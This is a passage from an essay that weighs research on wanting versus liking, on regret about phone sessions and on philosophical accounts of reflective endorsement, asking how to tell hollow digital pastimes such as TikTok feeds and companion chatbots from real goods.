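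Because users were randomly assigned, the chatbot's behaviour probably caused the extra cases, but it may not have done so by increasing wanting. The friendly versions started with higher ratings and then lost some of their appeal, while the cold versions gained appeal. That alone would increase the number of friendly-chatbot users whose liking fell. Since sadness was rising for most people anyway, many of those users would also be counted as wanting the chatbot more. Separation distress did rise slightly faster at higher doses, so wanting probably contributed, but fading novelty could account for much of the difference.

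### Working for minutes of TikTok

Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, measured wanting by how readily people would work for a reward, which is closer to what researchers do with rats. In their first experiment, 95 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 came in twice, about a week apart. On each visit they earned points towards a ten-minute break. The researchers told them that more points would mean more of the break on TikTok, or on Netflix at the other visit, and less of it reading magazines. (In fact everyone got the same amount of time.)

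Participants earned points by accepting challenges. Each challenge required them to click a mouse at between 30% and 90% of their top speed for 8 to 17 seconds, and paid two to five points. If they turned it down, they waited for the same length of time and got one point. The researchers then fitted a model to each person's choices. In its simplest form, the value of a challenge (SV) depends on its reward R and the effort E:

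SV = (β_R × R) − (β_E × E)

p(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + SV))

The two β terms describe how much the person cares about points and how much they mind clicking. In the best-fitting version of the model, extra effort put people off more when the challenge was already hard. α is the person's readiness to accept regardless of the offer. If a challenge has a value of zero, someone with an α of 0 accepts it half the time and someone with an α of 1 accepts it 73% of the time. Gunschera and colleagues used α to measure wanting, and measured liking by asking people three times during the break how pleasant they found TikTok or Netflix.

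People were about as willing to put in effort for TikTok as for Netflix, but they enjoyed TikTok less. There was strong evidence that the gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok. The Bayes factor was about 145, meaning the data were about 145 times more likely if the gap differed between the platforms than if it didn't. The difference in liking was clear but the difference in wanting was not, whereas incentive-sensitization theory predicts a gap that comes from stronger wanting.

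The second experiment was online and included 235 TikTok users, of whom 122 agreed that they felt addicted to TikTok and 113 disagreed. The gap between wanting and liking was about the same in both groups, and those who felt addicted liked TikTok more than the others did. In both experiments, the size of the gap on TikTok did not correlate with scores on the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, the most widely used questionnaire on the subject.

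Gunschera and colleagues conclude that TikTok probably doesn't affect people through the brain changes that Robinson and Berridge describe. Their results count against that explanation, but less decisively than the researchers suggest. They tested whether self-described addicts wanted TikTok more, and the data were only about 1.5 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one, which is hardly any evidence. The addicts' estimated wanting was slightly higher, and a moderate difference remains possible.

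Another result raises doubts about the measure. In one half of the second experiment, participants used TikTok in greyscale with the sound off. They found this much less pleasant, yet their readiness to work for it didn't change. Their wanting may have become detached from the quality of the reward, which is a feature of compulsive behaviour, but self-described addicts showed no more sign of this than anyone else. Alternatively, α may mostly reflect something other than wanting TikTok, such as a preference for clicking over sitting and waiting. Participants may also have still preferred silent grey videos to the magazines.

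The comparison with Netflix can also show only whether TikTok has an unusual effect, not whether both services make people want more than they enjoy. And a single measurement can't show whether anyone's wanting had grown, which is what the theory is about. *Research Insights on 'Problematic Use of Short Video'*, a review of psychological research, finds no good evidence that people need more and more short videos to get the same effect. Most teenagers in one set of surveys used TikTok for a steady three hours or so a day. That fits Gunschera and colleagues' conclusion, although time is a crude measure of wanting and is limited by how many free hours people have.

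Whether TikTok is addictive and whether it is hollow are separate questions. If people will work as hard for TikTok as for Netflix but enjoy it less, TikTok is more suspect by the liking test, whatever is happening in their brains. A viewer who spends two hours on dull videos has gained little from them even if her dopamine system is normal.

### Whether sadness and effort measure the same thing

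Kirk and colleagues measured how sad people feel when something ends, and Gunschera and colleagues measured how willing people are to work for something to begin. The two can differ widely. A smoker may go out in the rain to buy cigarettes but feel no sadness when one burns down. Someone who leaves a job after ten years may be sad on the last day but have no urge to go back.

Of the two, effort is closer to incentive salience. Sadness at parting is at least as close to liking as to wanting, because people are usually sorry when something pleasant stops. If so, Kirk and colleagues' wanting trend partly measures liking, which would help explain why the two trends moved together in most people. A better measure of wanting is their question about whether people wished they could talk to the chatbot about problems or decisions between sessions. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers with a question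 about using the chatbot's advice into a measure of reliance. Relationship-seeking chatbots increased reliance by only 2.7 points. Personal conversations increased it by 8.6 points, and that difference grew over the month.

Effort is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because people work for things they have good reasons to value. Unlike a rat pressing a lever hundreds of times, a person may be following a plan for self-improvement. This hardly matters in Gunschera and colleagues' task, since few people would work for five more minutes of TikTok to improve themselves, but it would matter a great deal for most worthwhile activities.

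Nobody in either experiment provided both measures. An experiment could easily let chatbot users click for extra minutes of conversation in the first week and again in the fourth. If their willingness to click rose while their enjoyment fell, that would be much better evidence than sadness on the last day that wanting had separated from liking. The experiment would also need to let people use the chatbot as much as they chose. Kirk and colleagues fixed the number of sessions, so they couldn't see whether anyone came back for more.

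### What surveys add

Several teams have asked people directly about wanting and liking. Ihssen and Wadsley (2020), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, gave 240 young adults, mostly students, four statements about urges to use social media and four about enjoying it. Urges correlated strongly with problematic use (0.63) and with how often people checked their accounts (0.57), while enjoyment correlated with neither. Incentive-sensitization theory predicts this pattern, but some of it may come from how the questions were worded. The researchers adapted their questions about problematic use from the criteria for substance addiction, which include craving, so people who report strong urges might score highly almost by definition.

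The result was weaker when the same researchers repeated the exercise with 411 people and registered their predictions in advance. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* (Wadsley and Ihssen, 2022), people who enjoyed social media more also reported more problematic use, although urges still predicted it better. Enjoyment better predicted how long people spent on social media each day. So urges may have more to do with picking up the phone and enjoyment with staying on it, and the late-night viewer could have a problem with either.

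Wadsley and Ihssen also used a reaction-time task in which people moved towards or away from logos on a screen. Participants moved towards social media logos faster than towards the logos of apps such as maps and weather. People with a stronger tendency to do this checked social media slightly more often but were no more likely to have problematic use, so the reaction times and the questionnaire probably don't both measure wanting.

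In the same survey, about 30% of participants believed they were addicted to social media, but only 6% reached the cut-off on a standard questionnaire. Gunschera and colleagues used one self-descriptive statement to choose their addicted group, so it may have included few people with severe problems. Some people might also say "I'm addicted to TikTok" to mean only that they like it a lot, which would explain why the group liked TikTok more.

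File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency*, tried to measure wanting without asking about desire. They asked people to imagine an activity and say how much willpower they would need to resist it. They reasoned that a recovering drinker may truthfully say he doesn't want a drink and still need a lot of willpower to refuse one. Across 14 substances and activities, including social media, gaming and work, people who did more of something said they would need more willpower to resist it, but they expected to enjoy it about as much as people who did less. The link with willpower was strongest for a question about going without for the next 24 hours, which a daily user would find harder than a weekly user.

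*A Proof of Concept Study to Assess the Imbalance of Self-Reported Wanting* (File, Bőthe and colleagues, 2023), a second paper on the same survey, subtracts liking from wanting to get a single score. It reports that 53.4% of social media users combined high wanting with low liking, compared with 25.8% of people who rated internet use in general. Both figures come from a chart that leaves out people who scored near the middle on both scales, and the survey asked only people who already thought they were overdoing the activity, so the 53.4% is weak evidence about ordinary users. The liking questions were also unreliable, because people's answers about how they would feel before, during and after an activity weren't very consistent with each other.

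The gap between wanting and liking television series grew with the amount of watching, and this link was stronger than for social media. This is the most relevant finding for Gunschera and colleagues' experiment, which compared TikTok with Netflix. If it also holds for Netflix, then Netflix isn't a neutral comparison, and finding equal wanting for both doesn't show that wanting for TikTok is normal.

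Each of these studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether heavy use increases wanting or whether people with strong urges become heavy users. Together, they make it fairly likely that urges and enjoyment play different roles in social media use, but they don't show that use causes the two to diverge.

### Good activities that look suspect

Even if researchers could measure wanting and liking perfectly, the gap between them would be a useful test only if it appeared for counterfeit goods and not for real ones.

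An hour of hard practice on an instrument passes the test only if wanting means a felt pull, because the player feels little of one. If wanting means willingness to exert effort, the player wants to practice a great deal but enjoys little of the hour, so practice looks worse than TikTok. Measuring wanting by how sad the player would be to give up the instrument for good would probably also show a gap between wanting and liking.

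File and colleagues discuss the similar case of a beginner who spends more and more time on the guitar but isn't developing a "music addiction". They suggest that the gap between wanting and liking can explain why, since a keen player's enjoyment rises along with the desire to play. That explanation works for a player who is having fun, but not for one who has reached a difficult stage and keeps going because she wants to be good. File and colleagues allow for outside incentives, such as payment, but her aim is her own. The test could exclude effort that serves an aim the person would defend, but it would then depend on what she endorses as well as on what she wants and likes.

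Researchers could also address this problem by measuring liking over a longer period. The player may feel satisfied after getting the passage right, and an evening with an old friend that included an argument may seem better in memory than it did at the time. But the longer researchers wait to ask, the more people will be judging whether the time was well spent, which is closer to the regret test.

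A healthy friendship could show rising wanting and falling liking on Kirk and colleagues' measures, because the excitement of a new friend wears off while attachment grows. They acknowledge this difficulty and reply that a real relationship also deepens in other ways. In their experiment, people felt less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it over the weeks, and the decline was faster for the relationship-seeking versions.

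This is a reasonable reply, but the effects behind it are small. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all the chatbots. It fell by around 2 points more over the month for the friendlier ones, but their average advantage on the same measure was about 10 points, so people with a friendly chatbot still felt better understood than people with a cold one. The experiment also had no comparison group talking to humans. For people paid to talk to the same stranger for ten minutes every weekday, the novelty might have worn off just as quickly, and four weeks might have been too short to improve their mental health. It is therefore hard to say how much of the pattern is specific to chatbots.

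Strong wanting isn't a warning sign by itself. *The Neurobiological Craving Signature (NCS) predicts social craving* (2026) reports that a pattern of brain activity that tracks how strongly people crave drugs and food also predicted how strongly they craved the company of others. A lonely person's longing to see a friend may therefore have much in common with a longing for a cigarette, but no one would call the friend a counterfeit for that reason.

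In File and colleagues' survey, people who worked more overtime said they would need more willpower to stop and expected to feel worse afterwards. That may be a good reason to work less, but it doesn't make their achievements hollow. In File and colleagues' second paper, the gap between wanting and liking grew with frequency for all nine substances and activities. They admit they have no evidence that the gap can distinguish a passion from a problem, because they didn't include any activity that people usually consider a passion.

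These mistakes are less likely when the test compares two things that serve the same purpose. TikTok and Netflix are both ways to fill a break, so if people will work equally hard for both but enjoy one less, that counts against the one they enjoy less. Comparing music practice with TikTok is much less informative, because people don't practise mainly for momentary pleasure. The level of enjoyment also matters, not just whether it is rising or falling. A chatbot that people still turn to when they find it boring is a better candidate for a counterfeit than one that has lost some novelty and gone from very enjoyable to quite enjoyable.

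Even then, the test can only detect counterfeits that people don't much enjoy. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the largest group was the 45.2% whose wanting and liking both rose. They pass the test, although some of them may have been enjoying an imitation of friendship.

Applying the test outside a laboratory is harder still, because companies can record what people do but not how much they enjoy it. *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience* (2021) uses neural networks to estimate wanting from large records of behaviour, but leaves out liking because it is difficult to measure outside controlled conditions. The experiments also haven't covered long sessions, such as a late-night viewer's second hour. Gunschera and colleagues asked about pleasure during breaks of five or ten minutes, when most people would still be glad to be watching.

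## What regret surveys measure and what they have found

A viewer can enjoy two hours of short videos and wish the next morning that she had gone to bed instead. Her session passes the liking test, because she got the pleasure she was drawn to, but fails the regret test. Regret is easier to study outside a laboratory than wanting or liking, since researchers can send a question to her phone as soon as she closes the app.

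### Regret, disappointment and guilt

Most psychologists define regret as the self-blame a person feels when she realizes, or imagines, that things would be better now if she had decided differently. Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues (2021) explain in *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* that, in the usual theory, a disappointed person compares what she got with what she expected from the option she chose, while a regretful person compares it with an option she turned down. Someone who stays up for a dull film is disappointed in the film, and regrets staying up only if she thinks she should have done something else.

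Guilt has more to do with other people than regret does. In *An Experimental Decision-Making Paradigm to Distinguish Guilt and Regret*, participants felt guiltier when they were responsible for harm to someone else than when they had harmed only themselves. Their average regret was also higher when someone else was harmed, but the difference was not clear.

A wish to have done something else is weaker than regret, because it needn't involve self-blame. A passenger on a delayed train may wish she were at the beach without thinking that she decided badly. In *I Wish I Had*, Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner (2022) treated the two as the same when they asked people whether they had ever regretted using their phones, and ordinary usage seems to support this. Matarazzo and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 336 people, who read about a woman making an important career decision. Readers expected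 her to feel strong regret about a free choice only if things turned out badly, but about a choice forced by circumstances even if things turned out well.

These judgements were about a fictional character, but they suggest that survey answers can be ambiguous. A chatbot user with nobody else to talk to may say she regrets her evenings with it and mean that she wishes she had a friend. Such a complaint about her circumstances doesn't show that the chatbot gave her nothing.

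People may also regret how they made a decision or how it turned out. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, left "regret" undefined in their survey so that participants could express both. A high score could therefore mean "I opened the app for no reason" or "what I saw was rubbish", and only the second is direct evidence that the content was hollow.

### A video, a session or ten years

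People can regret a single video, a whole session or years of a habit, and they can regret one without regretting the others. Someone might think each of forty clips was fine but regret how long they spent watching them all.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, collected volunteers' reports of individual YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*, volunteers flagged 3,362 videos between July 2020 and May 2021, and 71% of their reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. Tubefilter (2021) reports the journalist Casey Newton's objection that recommendations account for most of the time people spend watching, so they would account for most regrets even if recommended videos were no worse than others. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* also found that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they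 had searched for, a comparison that avoids this problem because it uses rates rather than totals.

The volunteers had signed up to report bad videos, so they may not resemble other viewers. They most often flagged misinformation, violence, hate speech and spam, and many of these reports sound like anger at a video rather than self-blame for watching it. Mozilla chose not to define regret strictly, and notes that some regrets appear only after weeks or months of recommendations.

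Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, found that people are more troubled by what they did in the short term and by what they failed to do in the long run. The Blog Herald's *Studies on regret suggest people are surprisingly good at making peace* quotes Gilovich's example of someone who "frittered away my time" and never learned to code or play an instrument. The morning after a long session, a viewer regrets the videos she watched, but ten years later she may have forgotten them and regret never learning an instrument. A bedtime survey can detect only her regret about the videos, so a pastime could pass the survey every night and still keep her from something she would have valued more.

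The evidence for this pattern is mixed. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a 2022 attempt by Yeung and Feldman to replicate that paper. They found the pattern in three of the original studies, with weaker effects, but not in a fourth. The fourth relied on people's memories of their own decisions instead of imagined scenarios, which makes it the most relevant to phone use. Silicon Canals describes a 2023 field study of 2,600 people that found the same shift over time but did not find that failures to act clearly dominated lifelong regrets.

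Psychologists have also disagreed about how much long-term regrets hurt. Daniel Kahneman thought that regrets over inaction are largely wistful and not very troubling. He ran three studies with his opponents, Gilovich and Medvec, and their paper *Varieties of Regret* reports that regrets over action mainly bring "hot" emotions such as anger. If Kahneman was right, long-term regret is poor evidence that what people did with those years was hollow. For example, a person who spent ten years learning the cello may be wistful about never having learned to code.

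### Which sessions people regret

Most studies of phone use measure regret by session. In an early example, *Reflect, not Regret* (2021), Cho, Choi and colleagues examined features within apps instead of treating each app as a single activity. According to Guo and colleagues' summary of the results, people regretted passive features such as the feed more than active ones such as search and messaging. They regretted checking the feed out of habit, getting sidetracked into recommendations, and staying too long. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues report that most of the regretted sessions began with a meaningful purpose and later turned into mindless consumption.

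Guo and colleagues followed 17 Android users in the United States for a week in the summer of 2024. When participants opened an app during a sampled period, they saw the question "why are you here" with answers such as communicating, getting information, browsing social media or having no specific goal. The researchers' software then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, participants reviewed their screenshots and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session".

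The researchers recorded 3,946 app sessions over the week. For five social media apps, they used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to sort 34,313 screenshots by activity. In a test sample, its labels matched those of human coders about 79% of the time.

Participants most regretted sessions they began with no specific goal, followed by sessions intended for browsing social media, finding entertainment or information, communicating, and, least of all, getting things done. Within the social media apps, they regretted recommended posts and comment threads most, and messaging and searching least. Intention, session length and the share of recommended content each predicted regret when the researchers held the other two constant. With all three held constant, the app itself had no clear effect (p = 0.058).

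Ahmed and colleagues followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for seven days. When a participant closed one of 12 apps, a short survey asked them to rate regret and meaningfulness and to say whether they had spent less or more time than intended. The researchers analysed 1,445 sessions, half of which lasted less than about 90 seconds.

The gap between intended and actual time correlated much more strongly with regret (0.48) than duration did (0.20). In separate regression models, the coefficients were 0.76 for the gap and 0.36 for duration. With both in the same model, the coefficient for the gap barely changed (0.72), but the one for duration fell by half, to 0.18. People seem to regret long sessions largely because long sessions tend to last longer than intended.

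This comparison is somewhat biased against duration. Software recorded how long each session lasted, but participants reported the gap between planned and actual time in the same survey as their regret. Someone who already feels bad about a session may infer that she stayed longer than she meant to. Researchers could avoid this by asking people, before they open the app, how long they plan to stay.

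Regret also seems to depend on what a session displaces. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, regret was about 0.3 points higher at night, even after adjustment for duration. They suggest that night-time sessions compete with sleep, but they defined night as midnight to ten in the morning, which includes sessions after people woke up. Regret was also 0.18 points higher after participants had used a productivity app, although the interval includes zero (−0.09 to 0.42). The interviews are more persuasive, since participants most often explained their regret by saying that they had opened social media to put off an unwanted task and had known this at the time.

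Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner asked 67 people to imagine that they had just spent a certain amount of time on their phones and regretted it. For sessions of less than five minutes, 29 of the reasons people gave said in effect that they would feel no regret, and none mentioned something else they could have done. For sessions of more than half an hour, nobody denied feeling regret, and 22 reasons mentioned a missed alternative. Duration may also matter, then, because there is little else to do with three spare minutes. But these sessions were imagined, and length may affect how people rate real sessions less than they think.

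### Broken intentions and hollow content

Together, the studies suggest that regret mainly reflects whether an activity was what people meant to do and what they gave up for it. Suppose the late-night viewer watches the same forty clips twice, once on a delayed train with nothing to read and once on the night before an exam. She will probably regret only the second session, even though the clips are equally hollow in both.

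Ahmed and colleagues' survey provides a more direct check of whether regret detects hollowness. If it did, people should mostly regret the sessions they found meaningless. The correlation between regret and meaningfulness was only −0.18, so each rating accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. This suggests that regret is a poor way to find empty experiences, although finding something meaningful doesn't prove that it is real, since a person can find a counterfeit friendship meaningful.

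Broken intentions can't explain everything either. Guo and colleagues compared three groups of sessions:

| Intention and activity | Sessions | Mean regret | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to communicate, and did nothing else | 46 | 2.87 | 3 |
| Meant to communicate, but also did other things | 90 | 3.02 | 3 |
| Meant to browse social media | 181 | 3.95 | 5 |

People who strayed from communicating regretted it only slightly more than those who didn't. People who had intended to browse had by far the most regret. The small difference between the first two rows may be partly an artefact, because a single screenshot of something else moved a session from one to the other, so someone who glanced at one post while sending a message would count as having strayed. But that doesn't explain why people so often regretted browsing they had planned.

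They may have broken a larger resolution, such as cutting down on social media, which the prompt didn't cover. Alternatively, feeds may give people less than messages do, in which case regret is some evidence of hollowness. The regression is weak evidence for this, because recommended content predicted regret even among sessions with the same length and intention. But several participants explained their regret by calling the content "random", which could mean that it was worthless or only that they hadn't chosen it.

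Samples of 17 and 21 people are too small to settle such questions, however many sessions they include, because sessions from the same person tend to be similar. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, about 20% of the variation in regret was between people, and the average participant rated about 69 sessions. The usual correction divides the number of sessions by 1 + (69 − 1) × 0.20, or 14.6. For estimating the average level of regret, 1,445 sessions from 21 people are therefore equivalent to about 99 sessions, each from a different person, and somewhat fewer because one participant supplied 17% of the total. The problem is smaller for comparisons between sessions from the same person.

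The participants weren't typical users either. Ahmed and colleagues recruited people who used social media for more than an hour or two a day, and their average age was 22. Five of Guo and colleagues' 17 participants had doctorates. Reviewing screenshots of their own phone use every evening for a week could also make people feel regret they would not otherwise have felt. Neither team randomly assigned people to activities, so a low mood might lead people both to open a feed and to regret more of what they do.

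Ahmed and colleagues also tried to predict regret before a session began, using only phone records and a smartwatch. They gave their best model two sessions from a person it had no earlier data on, one with more regret than usual for that person and one without. It picked out the session with more regret about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so there is still little substitute for asking new users. With earlier data from the same person, accuracy rose to 74%.

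### Guilt learned from public debate

Regret surveys can be inaccurate because people may have learned what they are supposed to regret. Newspapers and health authorities often describe heavy phone use as an addiction. According to SocPortal's *Instagram users overestimate their "addiction" to the social network, study reveals*, 18% of Instagram users in a survey by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood felt addicted, but only 2% showed symptoms of addiction. The researchers found 4,383 articles that described social media use as an addiction and 50 that described it as a habit.

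Anderson and Wood then tested whether this language affects how people judge themselves. According to Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media*, some participants read a US Surgeon General's warning that frequent, excessive use is addictive, and thought about their own "addictive" use of Instagram. Others answered the same questions without this introduction. Those who read the warning felt less in control, remembered more failed attempts to cut back, and blamed both themselves and the app more.

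The experiment measured self-blame rather than regret about particular sessions. But self-blame is central to the usual definition of regret, so a warning that increases self-blame would probably increase regret too. If so, reported regret could rise after a news story even if the app had not changed.

Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing a person's regret across activities. A general feeling that phones are bad would raise all of someone's scores, so it can't explain why they regret scrolling a feed more than texting. Ahmed and colleagues found that about 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions of the same person, so constant guilt accounts for little of it. Comparing activities only partly removes the bias, because the public criticizes feeds much more than messages. A fairer test would compare short videos with something that has an equally poor reputation, such as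 reality television.

Asking what people would rather have done can also help. Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner's participants suggested leisure, such as reading, exercise, cooking or seeing other people, more often than work, which is not what we would expect if learned guilt were mainly about productivity. One said she looked on Pinterest at things she could be doing instead of doing them. These answers are more informative than a regret score, but they may describe who someone would like to be rather than what she would have done with the time. They also depend on what else is available. Some participants regretted checking their email, while others named answering email as something they would rather have done.

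### Bad outcomes and lost friends

The person who nearly cancelled an evening with an old friend might go after all, then oversleep and miss a job interview. She may then regret going, but if her alarm had woken her, she would have been glad she went, even though the evening itself was the same. The readers in Matarazzo and colleagues' study also judged free choices by how they turned out.

The simplest way to exclude such hindsight is to ask before the outcome is known. Ahmed and colleagues discarded answers that arrived more than an hour after a session. Guo and colleagues preferred to wait until evening, because they thought people need time to compare what they did with the alternatives. Both choices are reasonable, since waiting gives people more time to think but also more time for luck to affect their answers. Researchers who have to ask late could ask people what they would have done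 given only what they knew at the time. That should at least separate poor decisions from unlucky ones, if people can set aside what they have since learned.

Friendship is harder to judge by regret. Suppose two people are close for ten years, until one betrays a secret and the other says she regrets ever having met him. If he cared about her for most of that time, she had a real friend for most of it, and a regret survey would wrongly count the whole friendship as counterfeit. Asking her again later may help, since anger often fades. She could also say which part she regrets, which may only be telling him the secret. If she would rather have spent the ten years without him, she rejects the friendship as a whole, though she might still be wrong about what it gave her.

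Besides these false alarms, regret surveys can also miss deception, because a person regrets a choice only if she can see that another option would have been better. Mozilla's volunteers flagged misinformation more than almost anything else, but they could flag only the videos they recognized as misinformation. A viewer who believed a false claim about Covid would have felt well informed and had no reason to report the video.

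Such people are hard to tell apart from people with nothing to regret. In Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner's survey, 18 people said they had never regretted using their phones, while 68 said they had and finished the questionnaire. Some of the 18 may use their phones well, and others may never have thought about how they use them. The researchers sent all 18 straight to the end of the survey, so their answers can't show which are which.

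The remedies for learned guilt don't work here. A user who wrongly believes that her chatbot cares about her will regret her evenings with it less than an evening of dull television, so comparing activities makes the chatbot look good. Asked what she would rather have done, she may say she would have liked to talk for longer. A better question is whether she would still be glad of those evenings if she understood how the chatbot works. To answer, she would have to consider facts she didn't have at the time, and she would be judging whether she endorses the evenings rather than reporting a regret.

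## What it means to endorse a preference on reflection

A woman with a false friend may never regret the evenings she spends with him. He is charming and asks about her work, but mocks her to other people as soon as she leaves. The endorsement test could still detect the problem, because it depends on what she would approve of if she knew the facts and had time to think. Philosophers disagree about what this approval consists of and why it should count for more than her ordinary desires.

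### Approval, regret and stated preference

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He stays at home and never regrets it, but he might never have regretted going to the party either. A lack of regret therefore doesn't show which evening was better, since the same reasoning would have favored the party if he had gone.

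Parfit's remedy is to consider how he would feel about each choice after making it. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, reading the play was the better way to spend the evening. Endorsing an activity therefore involves some comparison with the alternatives, whereas a person can lack regret simply because she never thought about them.

Endorsement also requires more than a stated preference. A smoker may truthfully say she wants a cigarette and still wish she didn't want it. Thinking for longer isn't always enough, since the woman with the false friend could think for an hour and still say she values him. Her approval counts as endorsement only if she would still approve after learning the truth. Survey answers are at best evidence of what people endorse.

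### Desires about desires

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, writing about free will rather than well-being, gave an influential account of what it means for a person to side with one of their desires. Sider explains the main terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is more specific, because the person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

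Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats drug addicts. The doctor might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, but never want to act on it. The doctor then has a second-order desire without a second-order volition, and doesn't endorse taking the drug.

An unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. If he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks the addict can sensibly say that the force that moved him was not his own. Another addict might have the same conflicting desires but not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls such a person a wanton.

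Used as a test, this makes an activity suspect when the person wants to be moved by a different desire. A late-night viewer who has decided to sleep but reaches for her phone resembles the unwilling addict, so her session fails the test. If she were a wanton, the test would not apply to the same two hours of video. The woman with the false friend passes because she is happy to be moved by her desire for his company. The test therefore detects only desires that people disown, and misses hollow things that they are happy to want.

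### Parfit's drug

Parfit describes a case in which someone fulfils a desire every day and seems to gain nothing. Suppose somebody injects you with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if an hour passes without an injection. You have ample supplies, so you never have to wait. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of each day as you did before.

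The example is an objection to summative theories, which add up the desires a person fulfils, weighted by strength, and subtract those left unfulfilled. Suppose that fulfilling each morning's desire adds 9 points and that your unfulfilled wish to be cured subtracts 500 over the year. By this count, the drug leaves you 365 × 9 − 500 = 2,785 points better off, although it is hard to believe your life has improved. You feel a strong pull, which Robinson and Berridge call incentive salience, but no pleasure.

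Parfit prefers theories that count only global preferences, which are about your life, or part of it, as a whole. In his example, an injection addicts you to a drug, and you wake each morning wanting more of it. Before the injection, you would prefer not to become addicted, and afterwards you would prefer to be free of the addiction. These theories count those two preferences but not each morning's desire, because you already took the morning desires into account when you formed your view of the whole.

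On this account, an activity is counterfeit if it fulfils many small desires but the person would rather not have it as part of her life. Someone who watches forty clips in a night may fulfil forty desires to see what comes next, yet prefer a month without such nights. Hard practice on an instrument is not counterfeit by this test, because the player wants the year of practice even if she dislikes most of the minutes.

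Global preferences can still rest on false beliefs. Parfit's Success Theory counts all of a person's preferences about her own life. If the woman wants her friends to be sincere, the theory implies that the deception is bad for her even if she never discovers it. But her approval of the friendship is also a preference about her life, and it depends on her not knowing about the deception.

### Railton's better-informed self

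In *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton deals with false beliefs by imagining an ideal adviser. The adviser to an actual person, A, is A+, who is the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, circumstances and history and of the laws of nature. To find out what is good for A, we ask what A+ would want A to want.

A+ has to consider what he would want to want if he were in A's actual position, rather than what he wants for himself, because his needs are different from A's. For example, A may badly need more information, which A+ has no use for because he already has all of it.

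Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful. Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation, rather than Lonnie-Plus's approval, make the fluids good for Lonnie. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus approves.

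On this view, a counterfeit is something a person wants only because she lacks some fact, has reasoned badly or has failed to imagine the alternatives vividly. The woman's adviser would know about the mockery and would probably want her to look for other friends. But the advice depends on what she is like. If she cares about amusing company but not sincerity, the adviser might tell her to carry on. Railton accepts that some people may have objective interests in things that others find repulsive. He would rather criticize those things as immoral or ugly than deny that they could be good for anyone.

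An objective list theorist could agree with the adviser in every case and still disagree about why. As Parfit explains, a Success Theorist thinks deception is bad for people because they don't want to be deceived, while a list theorist thinks they don't want to be deceived because it is bad for them. We can test for counterfeits without settling this, as long as both sides classify the same things as counterfeit.

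### Heathwood on genuine attraction

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, rejects the views that only second-order, global or better-informed desires count toward well-being. Heathwood would count people's actual desires, but only those that involve genuine attraction.

The word "want" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed to try to get it, so anyone who acts voluntarily does what they most want. In the sense of genuine attraction, to want something is to find it appealing and feel some enthusiasm for it. Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling, in which a man who has worked all morning longs for a walk. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance, and the man spends the afternoon with him instead. He wanted to visit in the behavioural sense, but the visit didn't appeal to him.

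The philosopher Warren Quinn gave a more extreme example, in which he imagined being in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He has no interest in hearing anything, so it is hard to see how turning on radios benefits him. Heathwood thinks Parfit's addict is probably in a similar state, fulfilling a merely behavioural desire each morning and gaining nothing from it.

If the drug did appeal to the addict, Heathwood would call it a benefit, even if the addict wished to be free of the desire. Parfit's example leaves out the illness, the worry about supplies and the disruption to work that make real addictions bad. Without those, Heathwood argues, introducing someone to the drug is more like introducing them to a new food or hobby. Parfit would disagree, because on his view the addict's global preference against the drug would still be decisive.

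For Heathwood, then, the most likely counterfeits are things that people keep pursuing without finding them appealing, such as the last dull hour of a video session. The false friendship could also be counterfeit, because what attracts the woman may be having a friend who cares about her, and she doesn't have one. Heathwood thinks that a person who is attracted to something and believes it is happening thereby takes pleasure in it, so the account is closer to the liking test than to the endorsement test.

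Approval and attraction can also apply to different periods. Heathwood describes a smoker who quits and spends a month resisting constant cravings. At every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, but the month is bad for him and the benefit comes later. If he died of an unrelated cause at the end of that month, he would have been better off smoking. An hour of hard practice may give the player little at the time, though she is right to endorse it as part of learning to play.

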